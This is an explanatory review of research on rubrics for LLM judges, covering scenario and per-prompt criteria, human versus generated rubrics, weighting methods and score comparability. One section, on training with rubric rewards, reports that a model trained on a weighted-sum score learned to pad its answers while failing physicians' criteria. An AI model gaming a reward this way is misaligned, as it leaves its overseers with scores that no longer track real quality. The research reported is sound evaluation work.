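The strongest result in favour of task criteria is also the oldest. Li, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Reliability of Large Language Models as Customized Evaluators*, had GPT-3.5 Turbo grade 200 responses to each of three tasks. In one version, the judge gave an overall score directly. In the other, it took the criteria for the task one at a time, explained and scored each, and then gave an overall score. These are the Pearson correlations with the human scores:

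| Task | Direct score | Criterion by criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining things to a five-year-old | 0.128 | 0.407 |
| Writing short stories | 0.199 | 0.282 |
| Solving maths word problems | None | −0.016 |

The direct maths scores have no correlation because the judge gave every solution the same score. With the criteria added, the judge still rated almost every solution as fully correct. For stories, the improvement depends on the measure, since Spearman's correlation fell from 0.217 to 0.200.

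The gain for explanations is large, but the criteria may account for only part of it. The second version also made the judge write several explanations before the overall score, which could help by itself. A fair control would have had the judge write the same amount about the response without any criteria. The human annotators had also scored the same criteria before giving their overall scores, so the judge and the annotators based their overall scores on the same criteria.

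In one example, the judge applied a criterion but was still too lenient. The task was to explain in simple language how perfume is made. The judge noted that a five-year-old might not know the word "condensed", yet gave the response 4 out of 5, while the human score was 3.

The study also tested whether GPT-3.5 could choose suitable criteria itself. For 252 everyday instructions, experts deleted 79% of the model's proposed criteria because they were unnecessary or invalid. For example, when the task was to write a brief description of period dramas, the model suggested creativity, tone and engaging language. The experts removed all three and added conciseness. The model proposed the sort of qualities that make up a generic rubric, so asking a weak judge to adapt the criteria to the task may achieve very little, though newer models may choose better.

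### Why the results differ

The four studies look at different changes to the prompt, and each has its own connection between the criteria and the labels:

| Study | What changed besides the criteria | How the criteria relate to the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Lail and Markham | Only the length of the prompt, by one sentence | Each sentence describes what its category tests |
| Kim and colleagues | The level of detail in the score descriptions | Raters had to match GPT-4's scores to qualify |
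| Murugadoss and colleagues | The question, from overall quality to one quality | The rubrics come from the raters' guidelines |
| Li, Cui and colleagues | The number of steps and explanations | The raters scored the same criteria |

Judge strength is the most obvious explanation for the differences, but the evidence for it is mixed. A capable judge should already check whether a maths answer is correct, so it should gain less from being told to. Murugadoss and colleagues' results partly fit this, since the full descriptions helped the smallest judges most. But GPT-5.4 mini gained only slightly more from Lail and Markham's sentences than GPT-5.4 did.

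Judge strength doesn't explain why the gain was large in 2023 and small in later studies, either. Li, Cui and colleagues and Murugadoss and colleagues both tested GPT-3.5 Turbo. Its correlation rose by 0.279 on the explanations in the first study, but by an average of only 0.044 in the second when the full rubric replaced the generic prompt. The two studies may have used different versions of the model, but the extra steps in the 2023 procedure and the choice of task are more likely causes.

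These links between the criteria and the labels probably inflate most of the gains. A test with such a link can show that criteria help a judge apply a standard the evaluator has already chosen, which is useful to a company that knows what it wants from a customer service reply. But the test can't show that the criteria bring the judge closer to the preferences of users who haven't seen the criteria.

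How much a criterion helps depends on the task. It can help when the judge can detect a fault but might give it little weight, such as a false claim in a well-written answer. It helps much less when the judge can't detect the fault, as when GPT-3.5 grades maths. A criterion that doesn't suit the task can be worse than none, which is probably what happened with FLASK's criteria. Scenario criteria also hurt GPT-4's grading in the Auto-J team's early experiments.

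Adding a short scenario sentence to a generic list therefore looks safer than replacing the whole list, because the judge can still use the general qualities if the sentence is slightly off. But the evidence for this is indirect, since no study here compares adding criteria to the list with replacing the list with those same criteria. Sonnet's maths result also shows that even one added sentence can do harm.

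### Judges that reason before grading

All of these results come from judges that did little or no reasoning before they answered. Lail and Markham turned reasoning off for GPT-5.4 to isolate the effect of the prompt, and the other three studies used models from 2024 or earlier. Many current judges can reason at length first, which could make scenario criteria more or less useful.

Extra reasoning would reduce the advantage of scenario-specific criteria if the judge used it to work out what matters for the task. GPT-5's results with Raghavendra and colleagues' coding rubrics, where extra reasoning made little difference, fit this idea.

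*Reasoning Is Not Free* (2026) gives a reason to expect the opposite in some cases. In its examples, reasoning helps judges with maths and code, where they have to check steps, but makes little difference on short factual questions. Sometimes it makes the verdict worse because the judge brings in irrelevant considerations. A reasoning judge with a generic list might mark the answer "Canberra" down for lack of depth, and a scenario-specific sentence about accuracy could prevent that.

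An evaluator could test this by running the four versions of the prompt from the autumn poem example on the same responses, with reasoning on and off. Lail and Markham's code is public, and RewardBench 2 has the responses and labels, so the main expense would be calls to the judge.

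## Is it better to write new criteria for every prompt?

Criteria for a single prompt can name exactly what its answer needs, which a list for a whole scenario can't do. Either people who know the subject write them, or a language model generates them before grading starts. On one difficult test, criteria written by people raised judges' accuracy by at least 25 points compared with using no criteria, while criteria that a judge wrote for itself usually added 2 to 7 points.

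The idea of writing criteria for each prompt dates from 2023. Prometheus, an open judge from that year, accepts custom criteria and, according to a comparison in *Praetor* (Leng, Jin and colleagues, 2025), can't grade without them. TICK (2024) has a model turn each prompt into a checklist, then uses the failed items to tell the responding model what to fix. WildBench (2024) gives the judge a checklist for each of its 1,024 requests from real chatbot users.

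### How a model generates a rubric

The simplest method tested in *RubricRAG* works like this:

1. A prompt tells the model to act as a physician who writes grading criteria for health answers. The model sees the user's message but no response.
2. The model lists what an answer should do, with positive points, and what it should avoid, with negative points. More important criteria get more points.
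3. A judge checks the response against each criterion, yes or no.
4. Software adds up the points for the criteria that the response meets and divides them by the total of the positive points.

In one example, a woman in labour at a small rural health post without a surgery unit asks what to do if there are complications. Physicians wrote 14 criteria for this question, and the open model Qwen3-14B generated 10. Here are some of each, in shortened form:

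| Physicians' criteria | Points | Generated criteria | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work with the staff to arrange emergency transport | 10 | Recommends immediate transfer to a hospital | 5 |
| Mentions serious warning signs | 9 | Lists warning signs that require a transfer | 4 |
| If the cord slips out, raise the hips and don't push it back | 7 | Gives clear steps for arranging transport | 3 |
| Advises manoeuvres that she can't perform on herself | −10 | Avoids suggesting home treatment | −5 |
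| Advises pulling strongly on the baby's head | −10 | Does not downplay the urgency | −4 |

The generated criteria are sensible but general, and they leave out what to do about the cord. They also contain a serious mistake. All five negative criteria describe good behaviour, so a response that avoids suggesting home treatment meets one of them and loses 5 points. The positive criteria add up to 17 points and the negative ones to −17, so a response that did everything right would score 0.

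This mistake may be common. Across 300 questions, physicians' answers scored an average of −0.035 under rubrics generated this way, compared with 0.366 under the physicians' rubrics.

The physicians' list isn't perfect either. It awards 7 points for suggesting light pressure in a long labour, but takes off 10 for suggesting light abdominal pressure to stimulate contractions.

Before generating criteria, RubricRAG's own method finds the 20 most similar questions in a collection that already has physicians' rubrics and puts their rubrics into the prompt as examples. For the woman in labour, the resulting criteria were more specific, and only one of the five negative criteria had the wrong sign.

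### How large is the gap between human and generated criteria?

In March 2026, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RubricBench*, tested how much the source of the criteria matters. They took 1,147 pairs of responses from existing datasets in which people had marked the better one. For each prompt, two annotators separately wrote yes-or-no items without seeing the responses, and a senior reviewer merged their lists. Most prompts ended up with four to six items. The same judges then picked the better response under three conditions:

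| Judge | No criteria | Judge's own criteria | Human criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

The human criteria led by 22 to 28 points across all seven judges tested. More computation did not close the gap. Gemini 3 Flash stayed at about 57% as it generated more rubrics, up to 32, but reached 75.4% with two items drawn at random from the human list.

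Newer models have the same problem. In *Support Vector Rubrics* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.4 was right on 61.1% of the RubricBench pairs without criteria and 60.3% with criteria it wrote itself.

The benchmark makes generated criteria look worse than they would on ordinary prompts, because the team looked for pairs that mislead judges. In many of these pairs, the worse response is much longer, better formatted or more confident. Choosing such pairs is also why some judges score below 50%.

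### Missed and invented requirements

Zhang and colleagues also checked how many of the human criteria each generation method covered. TICK's checklists covered 26% of them, and 74% of TICK's items matched no human criterion. CheckEval, which starts from general criteria written by people, covered 54% of the human criteria, but 69% of its items had no match among them.

A criterion that matches none of the human-written ones isn't necessarily bad, since two experts working separately would also write different lists. In *From Cases to Criteria* (Deng, Huang and Zhao, 2026), one method's criteria resembled the human ones less than plain generated criteria did, but made the judge more accurate (50.9% against 47.1%).

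Other unmatched items lead the judge to the wrong verdict. One RubricBench prompt reads "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings", with no interest rate. The human criteria require the response to notice that the rate is missing, ask for it and avoid calculating with a guessed rate. The generated criteria check the arithmetic instead. They led the judge to reject a response that asked for the rate and accept one that assumed 3%.

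The human criteria are debatable here. Many users might prefer a response that would fail the item against guessing, such as "At 3% a year, a single deposit would grow to about 291,000. What rate do you expect?" But the generated criteria did not cover the central problem with the prompt, which careful arithmetic cannot fix.

The gap was largest on safety prompts, where Gemini 3 Flash picked the right response about a quarter of the time with its own criteria and 91% of the time with human criteria. A quarter is far below what random guessing would score. A generated checklist can reward a response for helping when it should have refused. The safety set has only about 80 pairs, but a difference this large is unlikely to be sampling noise.

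### Do generated criteria pick better medical answers?

RubricRAG compared rubrics at different levels of detail on questions from HealthBench, an OpenAI test with rubrics written by 262 physicians. Judges were most accurate when they used the physicians' criteria for the individual question. When they used the same 5 criteria for every question, they often scored good and bad answers equally because both met the criteria.

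However, the comparison favours question-specific criteria because of how the researchers made the bad answers. They had a model write each one to satisfy rubrics from unrelated questions, so the answers were likely to lack what a question-specific rubric checks for. The good answers, written by physicians, are also a doubtful standard. When *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* repeated the comparison, the physician's answer did better under the expert rubrics only about 60% of the time.

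RubricRAG compared the scores that physicians' answers received under generated rubrics with their scores under physicians' rubrics. The Spearman correlation was 0.43 when the rubrics were generated without examples and 0.55 with similar questions as examples. The examples also reduced the share of physicians' criteria that the generated rubrics missed, from 56% to 41%, but made the rubrics more repetitive.

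Deng and colleagues later ran RubricRAG's test of good answers against bad ones on 255 questions, counting ties as failures. The good answer scored higher 56% of the time with the physicians' rubrics, 48% with RubricRAG's and 40% with plain generated ones.

The interventional transfer study tests whether improving an answer according to a generated rubric also improves it according to the expert rubric. A model edited answers to 105 HealthBench questions to meet every generated criterion. With rubrics from Claude Opus 5, the edited answers met 11% of the expert criteria they had previously failed. Rubrics from two other models produced no clear gain. When the model instead edited answers to fail every generated criterion, the edited answers failed 55% to 70% of the expert criteria they had previously met.

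Some of that difference is expected, because an answer that fails every criterion on one list will probably score badly on any other. Still, given this result, generated rubrics seem better suited to catching a drop in quality than to guiding improvements.

### Writing criteria and applying them are different skills

A judge can fail because its criteria are poor or because it can't apply good ones. *Learning to Judge* (Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi, 2026) separates these causes with a procedure called GER-Eval. Five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, wrote criteria for four datasets. The models then scored responses using their own criteria and human ones, and some also used criteria written by another model. The criteria cover a whole dataset rather than one prompt, and all the models are now old.

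The models wrote five to eight criteria per dataset, most of which corresponded to human ones. They had more trouble applying criteria. With human criteria, the models' scores correlated with people's scores at 0.77 to 0.82 for everyday conversations, but only at −0.09 to 0.30 for summaries of biomedical papers. The models didn't agree with each other on these summaries either. Their agreement on GPT-4o's criterion "accuracy" was 0.11, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

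Siro and colleagues measured how often a model gave the same score with and without examples in the prompt. Averaged over all models and datasets, the rate was 69% with the models' own criteria and 71% with human criteria. These figures don't support their conclusion that models apply their own criteria more consistently than human ones.

GER-Eval and RubricBench seem to disagree about where judges fail, since RubricBench's judges did well once they had human criteria. The content of the criteria probably explains the difference. A judge can answer "Does the response ask for the interest rate?" just by reading the response, but scoring the accuracy of a biomedical summary takes expert knowledge.

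### Revising criteria before use

In *SPRI* (Zhan, Azmat and colleagues, 2025), one model drafts criteria for a prompt, and a second model scores the draft from 1 to 5 and suggests changes. The first model revises the draft until it scores at least 4 or has been through four rounds. The drafting prompt includes three human-written rubrics for the same type of task as examples.

Zhan and colleagues tested SPRI on BIGGEN BENCH, where human-written criteria for each prompt had already done better than broader ones. These are the correlations with human scores:

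| Criteria | GPT-4o mini | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Generic list from MT-Bench | 0.416 | 0.421 |
| FLASK's domain criteria | 0.358 | 0.360 |
| SPRI without examples | 0.410 | 0.410 |
| SPRI with three examples | 0.472 | 0.480 |
| Human-written for each prompt | 0.550 | 0.556 |

Without the three human-written examples, SPRI did slightly worse than the generic list, despite its rounds of criticism. The examples seem to account for most of its success. They take little work to provide, because the same three are reused for every prompt of that type.

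Leng and colleagues trained Praetor, a judge with 7 billion parameters, on about 947,000 graded examples with criteria for each question. They also trained a version on criteria shared by all questions of the same type. The question-specific version correlated better with the reference scores (0.76 against 0.73) and agreed with more of the pairwise labels (65.7% against 63.4%). The comparison is fairly clean, but some of the test sets came from the same process as the training data, which may favour question-specific criteria.

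### The trade-off with scenario-specific criteria

| | Scenario-specific | Generated for the prompt | Written by experts for the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of writing | Once per scenario | At least one model call per prompt | Expert time for every prompt |
| What they tend to miss | Anything particular to the prompt | Unstated requirements | Points the expert overlooked |
| What they wrongly add | Criteria that don't apply | Demands nobody made | Personal preferences |
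| Same criteria next time | Yes | Only if the evaluator saves them | Yes |

WritingBench, SPRI and Praetor each compare generated criteria with broader ones. Criteria written for the individual prompt did better in all three tests, though SPRI's advantage depended on its examples. RubricBench's large gap is not a reason to go back to scenario lists, because RubricBench doesn't compare them with generated criteria.

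Better generated criteria take more work to produce. *Rubricon*, by Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026), starts with five draft rubrics and keeps the one that best separates a strong model's responses from a weak model's. It then adds missing requirements, partly by having a model write deliberately bad responses and looking for faults that the rubric doesn't cover. Finally, it deletes items that the weak model passes clearly more often than the strong one and items that an evasive answer could satisfy.

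This procedure raised the average correlation with expert-rubric scores from 0.36 for a single draft to 0.43 after two rounds. After one round, a rubric had about 27 items. Tkachenko and colleagues check each item three times in separate calls, so scoring one response takes about 80 calls, while a judge with a scenario list might need only one.

The deletion step could also remove a good criterion. If the strong model's answer rambles and the weak model's is brief, a criterion that requires a short answer will look like a mistake.

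Generated rubrics vary from run to run, which is a smaller problem for averages than for individual prompts. When Deng and colleagues generated new rubrics for 230 RubricBench prompts three times, the judge's accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.7 points, compared with 1.2 points for the fixed human rubrics. But for a single prompt, one rubric might require a warning that another leaves out. Because two models could then face different requirements, an evaluator should generate the rubric once, save it and use it for every response to that prompt.

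### Keeping a fixed core

A hybrid rubric keeps some criteria fixed and adds others for each prompt. Praetor's training data loosely follow this pattern. A model turns a fixed guideline, which covers following the instruction, factual and logical correctness, and style, in that order, into criteria for each question. For the question about acetaminophen, an evaluator could keep "makes clear when to see a doctor" for all medical advice and add "gives the daily maximum" for this prompt. Generated criteria are weakest on safety, so safety criteria are an obvious choice for the fixed part, although none of these studies tests that arrangement.

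Other hybrids reuse old criteria. RubricDuo, the method from Deng and colleagues, looks for the same requirement in rubrics for different topics. Suppose a user wants a hotel for two nights for at most $300, including taxes and fees. The rubric for another hotel request may only limit the nightly rate, but one for a restaurant booking may check that the total includes the service charge. RubricDuo can adapt the restaurant criterion to the hotel request.

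On RubricBench, this raised accuracy from 47.1% with plain generated rubrics to 53.3%, still far below the 75.1% with human rubrics. The gain depended on which model wrote the rubrics. It was 9.5 points with Qwen3.5-flash but only 1.0 point with the newer Qwen3.8-flash, which wrote better rubrics unaided.

Sun and colleagues report a much better result without writing new criteria for each prompt. A model compares pairs of responses in which people preferred one, and writes criteria that tell the two apart for a shared bank. A small network then learns which criteria suit which prompts and picks six for each new prompt. With gpt-oss-120b as the judge, accuracy on RubricBench was 82.8%, compared with 59.0% using the judge's own criteria and 83.1% using human ones.

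If this result holds elsewhere, writing new criteria for every prompt may be unnecessary. But the bank comes from more than 36,000 human preferences in HelpSteer3, one of the datasets RubricBench takes its pairs from. Sun and colleagues removed overlapping text, but the bank may still reflect how those annotators choose. The other methods that generate criteria reach only about 60% on this benchmark, so the result needs a test on pairs from an unrelated source.

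### When are experts worth the cost?

The case for expert criteria is strongest for safety. Even Sun and colleagues' bank reached only 83.8% on RubricBench's safety pairs, compared with 92.5% for human criteria. Experts also help when a prompt contains a trap, such as a missing interest rate or an impossible request, and when a correct answer depends on knowledge that the judge lacks.

The choice also depends on how many times an evaluator will use each prompt. A hospital that tests every new model on the same 200 questions pays for the rubrics once and can use them for years. A company that grades responses to thousands of new customer messages a day can't have an expert write criteria for each one, so it must choose among scenario lists, generated criteria and hybrids.

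Experts can start from a model-generated rubric, which is faster than writing a new one. Tkachenko and colleagues recommend that experts always review and improve generated rubrics, as experts did with DeCE's legal checklists. Reviewers should look especially for missing requirements, which are harder to notice than bad items on the list. It may help to write down what a good answer needs before reading the model's draft.

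## How are scores on separate criteria combined, and can they be compared across tasks?

Once a judge has graded a response on each criterion, the evaluator usually wants one overall score. The standard method is a weighted sum, as in Raghavendra and colleagues' coding rubrics:

score = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_K v_K

Here K is the number of criteria, the weights w add up to 1, and each v is 1 if the criterion is met and 0 if not. If the criteria are scored from 1 to 5, each v is that score.

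The simplest choice is to give each of the K criteria the same weight, 1/K. *Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how this can go wrong. A user asks for the capital of France, and the rubric has three criteria: a correct answer, a heading and a friendly closing. One response just answers "Paris". Another names the wrong city but has a heading and a friendly closing, so it scores 2/3 while the correct response scores 1/3.

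| | Equal weights | Correctness counts three times as much |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 |
| Right answer, no extras | 1/3 | 0.6 |
| Wrong answer, both extras | 2/3 | 0.4 |

The larger weight fixes this example, but only narrowly. If correctness counted twice as much as each extra, the two responses would tie. If it counted three times as much but the rubric had four extras, a wrong answer with all four would beat a correct answer with none by 4/7 to 3/7. The right weight for an essential criterion therefore depends on how many minor ones are in the rubric.

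### Weights from pairwise comparisons

Experts can set the weights, but many evaluators ask a model to do it. In Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026), *From Structure to Validity*, for example, a model rates the importance of each criterion from 1 to 5, and each rating divided by the total becomes a weight. Yang and colleagues suspect that models are bad at weighing a whole list at once. Their alternative, Importance-Aware Criteria Weighting, compares two criteria at a time:

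1. A model reads the user's prompt and the rubric, then decides which of two criteria should carry more weight, or that neither should. It does this in both orders, and a preference counts only if the two answers match.
2. Software enters the results in a comparison matrix. With a ratio of 3, the entry is 3 if the row's criterion is more important than the column's, 1/3 if it is less important, and 1 otherwise.
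3. The weights are the matrix's principal eigenvector, scaled to add up to 1.
4. If the comparisons contradict each other too much, the model repeats them all with its earlier answers and reasons in view. The new matrix replaces the old one only if it is more consistent.

This is the matrix for the question about France:

| | Correct answer | Heading | Friendly closing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 1 | 3 | 3 |
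| Heading | 1/3 | 1 | 1 |
| Friendly closing | 1/3 | 1 | 1 |

An eigenvector is a list of numbers that keeps its proportions when the matrix multiplies it. Multiplying this matrix by (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) gives (1.8, 0.6, 0.6), which is three times the original list. The multiplier, 3, is the eigenvalue, and the principal eigenvector is the one with the largest eigenvalue.

The eigenvalue also measures consistency. It equals the number of criteria, here 3, when one set of weights can reproduce every comparison, and it rises as the comparisons conflict. Suppose the model prefers correctness to the heading, the heading to the closing, and the closing to correctness. No weights can satisfy all three preferences. The eigenvalue is 4.33, and the weights come out equal. If the model instead prefers correctness to both extras and the heading to the closing, the eigenvalue is 3.14 and the weights are about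 0.58, 0.28 and 0.14. It isn't exactly 3 because the matrix records every preference as 3, although two steps of 3 should make 9. To compare rubrics of different sizes, the method calculates a consistency index and divides it by the average index of random matrices of the same size:

consistency index = (largest eigenvalue − K) / (K − 1)

Yang and colleagues tested the weights on six sets of response pairs. Every method used the same criteria and the same verdicts on them, so only the weights differed. These are the percentages of pairs in which the preferred response scored higher:

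| | Equal weights | Best of seven other methods | Pairwise comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| RubricBench | 77.1 | 78.2 | 79.5 |
| ResearchQA, scholarly questions | 58.3 | 61.0 | 61.2 |
| JudgeBench | 76.2 | 77.2 | 78.3 |
| RM-Bench, chat | 74.0 | 76.0 | 76.9 |
| RewardBench, hard chat | 80.5 | 81.6 | 81.8 |
| RewardBench 2, explicit constraints | 72.0 | 75.6 | 76.2 |

The gains over equal weights range from 1.3 to 4.2 points. Asking the model for all the weights at once changed accuracy by less than a point in either direction. The lead over the best other method is small, and some of it may come from tuning, because the team chose the ratio and the consistency threshold separately for each benchmark. Still, every ratio of 2 or more that they tried beat the best other method on average across four of the benchmarks.

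The choice of judge affects accuracy much more than the weights do. On JudgeBench with equal weights, accuracy was 58.9% when GPT-4.1 mini checked the criteria and 80.2% when Gemini 3.5 Flash did.

One round of comparisons takes K(K − 1) calls, or 90 for ten criteria. With GPT-4.1, the method used about 40,000 to 186,000 input tokens per prompt. But the weights don't depend on the response, so an evaluator can calculate them once and use them to grade any number of responses to that prompt.

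### When criteria overlap

Overlapping criteria can count the same strength several times. In another example from Yang and colleagues, two responses are about "longer hours", which could mean opening or working hours. One explains the benefits and drawbacks. The other is less informative but makes a recommendation, which satisfies three overlapping criteria, so it wins when the criteria have equal weights.

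Conversely, a response can lose several points for one mistake. *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* therefore tells its rubric writers to put each factual claim in exactly one criterion.

 

That 2026 benchmark also splits any criterion that joins two conditions with "and". *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026), by contrast, allows overlapping criteria. It has a model write criteria in several roles and deletes only exact duplicates, because similar criteria from different roles may indicate that a point is important. Repetition is a reasonable way to find out what matters, but an explicit weight would record importance more clearly.

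Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, remove criteria that substantially overlap, then lower the weights of remaining criteria whose scores tend to rise and fall together. Suppose a rubric has three criteria with equally variable scores, two of which correlate at 0.8 while the third is independent. Their formula gives weights of about 0.30, 0.30 and 0.40. The correlated pair's share falls only from 67% with equal weights to 60%, so the formula reduces double counting but doesn't eliminate it.

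With GPT-4o as the judge, correlation-based weights reached 73.3% accuracy on JudgeBench, compared with 70.0% for equal weights and 72.4% for weights assigned by a model. Qian and colleagues found no consistent benefit. When they kept the criteria and verdicts fixed, switching from model-assigned to correlation-based weights lowered accuracy by 1.0 point with one judge and raised it by 0.3 points with another. Correlation-based weights may help little when a rubric's criteria don't repeat each other.

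Correlation is also an imperfect sign of overlap, since a good response tends to do well even on unrelated criteria. In *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026), five supposedly distinct criteria correlated at 0.45 to 0.74, which suggests they measure two or three underlying qualities. Yet each criterion added information to the decision to accept or reject a piece of work. An evaluator should read two correlated criteria before merging them.

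### Essential criteria and overall scores

Some failures should not be open to compensation. *KWBench* (2026), a test of professional work, gives a response 0 if it fails any mandatory criterion. Otherwise the score is:

score = 0.40 + 0.35 × (share of good-to-have criteria met) + 0.25 × (share of ideal criteria met)

The reasoning is that a financial model with the wrong discount rate is harmful even if it is well written. Under this rule, the wrong answer about France would get 0, and the plain, correct answer would get at least 0.40.

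*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) grades software changes using a strict rule and a milder one. A change that fails a "gate", such as the requirement to leave the project's own tests untouched, scores 0. Failing a "blocker" caps the score, for example at 0.60. The cap has to be low enough to change which answer scores higher. With equal weights, a cap of 0.60 would reduce the wrong answer about France from 0.67 to 0.60, still well above the right answer's 0.33.

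Partial credit can help distinguish between models that rarely earn full marks. Four of the seven models that Vrdoljak and colleagues tested earned full marks on only 1% to 4% of their runs, but their average scores ranged from 32% to 40%, with one model clearly ahead of the other three.

If a scoring rule gives no credit to a response that fails an essential criterion, one mistake by the judge can take away the whole score, so such rules work best where the check is reliable. In ExpertCrowd-SWE, programs do almost all the checking, and criteria graded by an LLM account for only 0.85% of the total weight.

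An evaluator can also show the judge all the criteria and let it choose the overall score, as Themis does. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) calls this implicit aggregation and calls a weighted sum explicit aggregation. With implicit aggregation, the evaluator doesn't have to set exact weights but can't see how much each criterion counted.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) compares these approaches when a judge's scores are used to train a model. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical questions, then measured how many points it earned on HealthBench's question-specific criteria (coverage) and on separate physician-written criteria that it had not trained on (appropriateness):

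| How training combined the criteria | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum with different weights | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Groups in which every criterion must hold | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| One overall score from the judge | 34.9 | 36.7 |

With a weighted sum, a reminder to drink water can earn as much as the correct decision to send someone to hospital, and is much easier to produce. The trained model answered "My baby has a fever" with about 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case. Grouping the criteria or asking for an overall score helped, while changing the weights didn't, but neither of the two helpful changes returned appropriateness to its starting level.

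Training gives a model many chances to exploit a scoring rule, so the damage is probably smaller in an ordinary evaluation. The damage also depends on the task. On writing tasks, training with a weighted sum raised appropriateness by 16 points.

### Is a 4 for writing better than a 3 for maths?

A model that averages 4 out of 5 for writing and 3 for maths may still be better at maths than at writing. The two rubrics measure different things, so a 4 for originality can't be compared directly with a 4 for correct working. The maths problems may also be much harder than the writing prompts, or the judge may score writing more leniently, like the one that gave every AI story a 5 for creativity.

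These differences affect any average across tasks. Here are two imaginary models:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | 4.5 | 4.0 |
| Maths | 3.0 | 3.6 |
| Average with 80% writing, 20% maths | 4.20 | 3.92 |
| Average with 50% writing, 50% maths | 3.75 | 3.80 |
| Average with 20% writing, 80% maths | 3.30 | 3.68 |

Model A wins if more than about 55% of the prompts are about writing, and otherwise Model B wins. The ranking therefore depends on which prompts were chosen, even if both models stay the same.

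Real rankings shift in this way. In *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025), 29.5% of model pairs swapped order between science questions and questions about art and sports. In the user preference dataset that *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) examines, none of the eight Claude models made the overall top 20, but three were in the top five for data processing and analysis. The mix matters less when the tasks are alike. In *DashArena* (2026), where every task is to build an interactive data dashboard, giving each topic equal weight swapped only two neighbouring models.

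Pooling all the items, as InFoBench does, also gives more weight to prompts with longer checklists. *An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation* (2026), whose tasks have between 16 and 77 criteria each, avoids this by scoring each task first and then averaging the task scores equally.

### Ways to compare tasks

The safest remedy is to report each category separately. A reader who wants a model for maths can then ignore the writing scores. If the evaluator also needs an overall score, the mix of categories in it should match the intended use, and the evaluator should publish that mix. Readers still can't tell from separate scores whether a model is better at writing than at maths, but few decisions depend on that comparison.

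Win rates against a fixed baseline put every category on the same scale. HREF, for example, compares each model's responses with those of Llama-3.1-405B. A 70% win rate means that the model's response beat the baseline's 70% of the time, whether the task is writing a poem or solving an equation. But a win rate doesn't measure the margin, and it depends on what the baseline is good at. A model could win 70% of writing comparisons and 45% of maths comparisons just because the baseline is weak at writing and strong at maths.

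Standardising scores means measuring how far a model is from the average of a group of models:

standardised score = (model's score − group average) / group's standard deviation

Suppose the group averages 4.2 for writing with a standard deviation of 0.2, and 2.8 for maths with a standard deviation of 0.8. Standardising turns Model A's scores of 4.5 for writing and 3.0 for maths into 1.5 and 0.25, and Model B's 4.0 and 3.6 into −1.0 and 1.0. The new scores describe Model B more fairly because they show that it is below average at writing and above average at maths. But with equal numbers of writing and maths prompts, Model A now has the higher average, 0.88 to 0, whereas Model B had the higher raw average, 3.8 to 3.75. The half-point gap in writing counts for much more after standardising because the group's writing scores are so close together. If they are close because the judge gives nearly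 everyone a 4, standardising magnifies noise.

Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, found that a judge may separate good from bad responses sharply on one criterion and barely at all on another, so equal weights don't give the two equal influence. They rescaled the scores so that meeting any criterion added the same amount on average. With Mistral 7B as the judge, this lowered the share of response groups ranked entirely correctly from 75.3% to 70.3% on one dataset and from 14.9% to 12.4% on another. This happened partly because enlarging a small gap between the scores of good and bad responses also enlarges the random errors in those scores.

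Standardising scores can also hide a failure that every response shares. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) warns that rescaling scores within a group could give full credit for an essential criterion that every response failed.

More elaborate statistical methods estimate each model's ability separately from task difficulty. Even so, *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) points out that the ranking can depend on whether the analyst treats differences between tasks as part of a model's capability or as measurement error.

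### Do judges follow the rubric or the numbers?

All these calculations assume that a 4 reflects the rubric's description of a 4. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, tested this by reversing the scale, so that the description for 5 went with 1, and so on, while the criteria stayed the same. If a judge follows the descriptions, subtracting its reversed score from 6 should give its original score.

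Judges sometimes change their scores even when the prompt is identical, so the team also ran the normal prompt twice. The difference between the two rates of agreement shows the effect of reversing the scale. These are the results for five of the seven judges on news summaries:

| Judge | Same score when repeated | Same score when reversed | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 90% | 65% | 25 |
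| Gemma 4 31B | 98% | 81% | 17 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 78% | 71% | 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 82% | 4 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 81% | 78% | 3 |

The difference exceeded 2 points in 30 of the 35 pairs of judge and benchmark. Gemma 4 is much more sensitive to the reversal than its near-perfect consistency suggests, although it looks almost as robust as GPT-5.4 on the reversed scores alone.

Agreement of 65% to 82% suggests that the rubric's descriptions mostly determine the score, because a judge that kept giving the same numbers would match its earlier scores only where it had given a 3. The test doesn't prove that scores on the normal scale are wrong, since a scale on which 1 means excellent is unusual and may confuse some judges.

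The effect can still change a ranking. On BIGGEN BENCH, five of the seven judges ranked the systems identically in both directions, but the other two put a different system first. The size of the effect also varies by criterion. On news summaries, for six of the seven judges, it was largest for coherence or relevance and smallest for consistency with the source, which the judge can check against a text.

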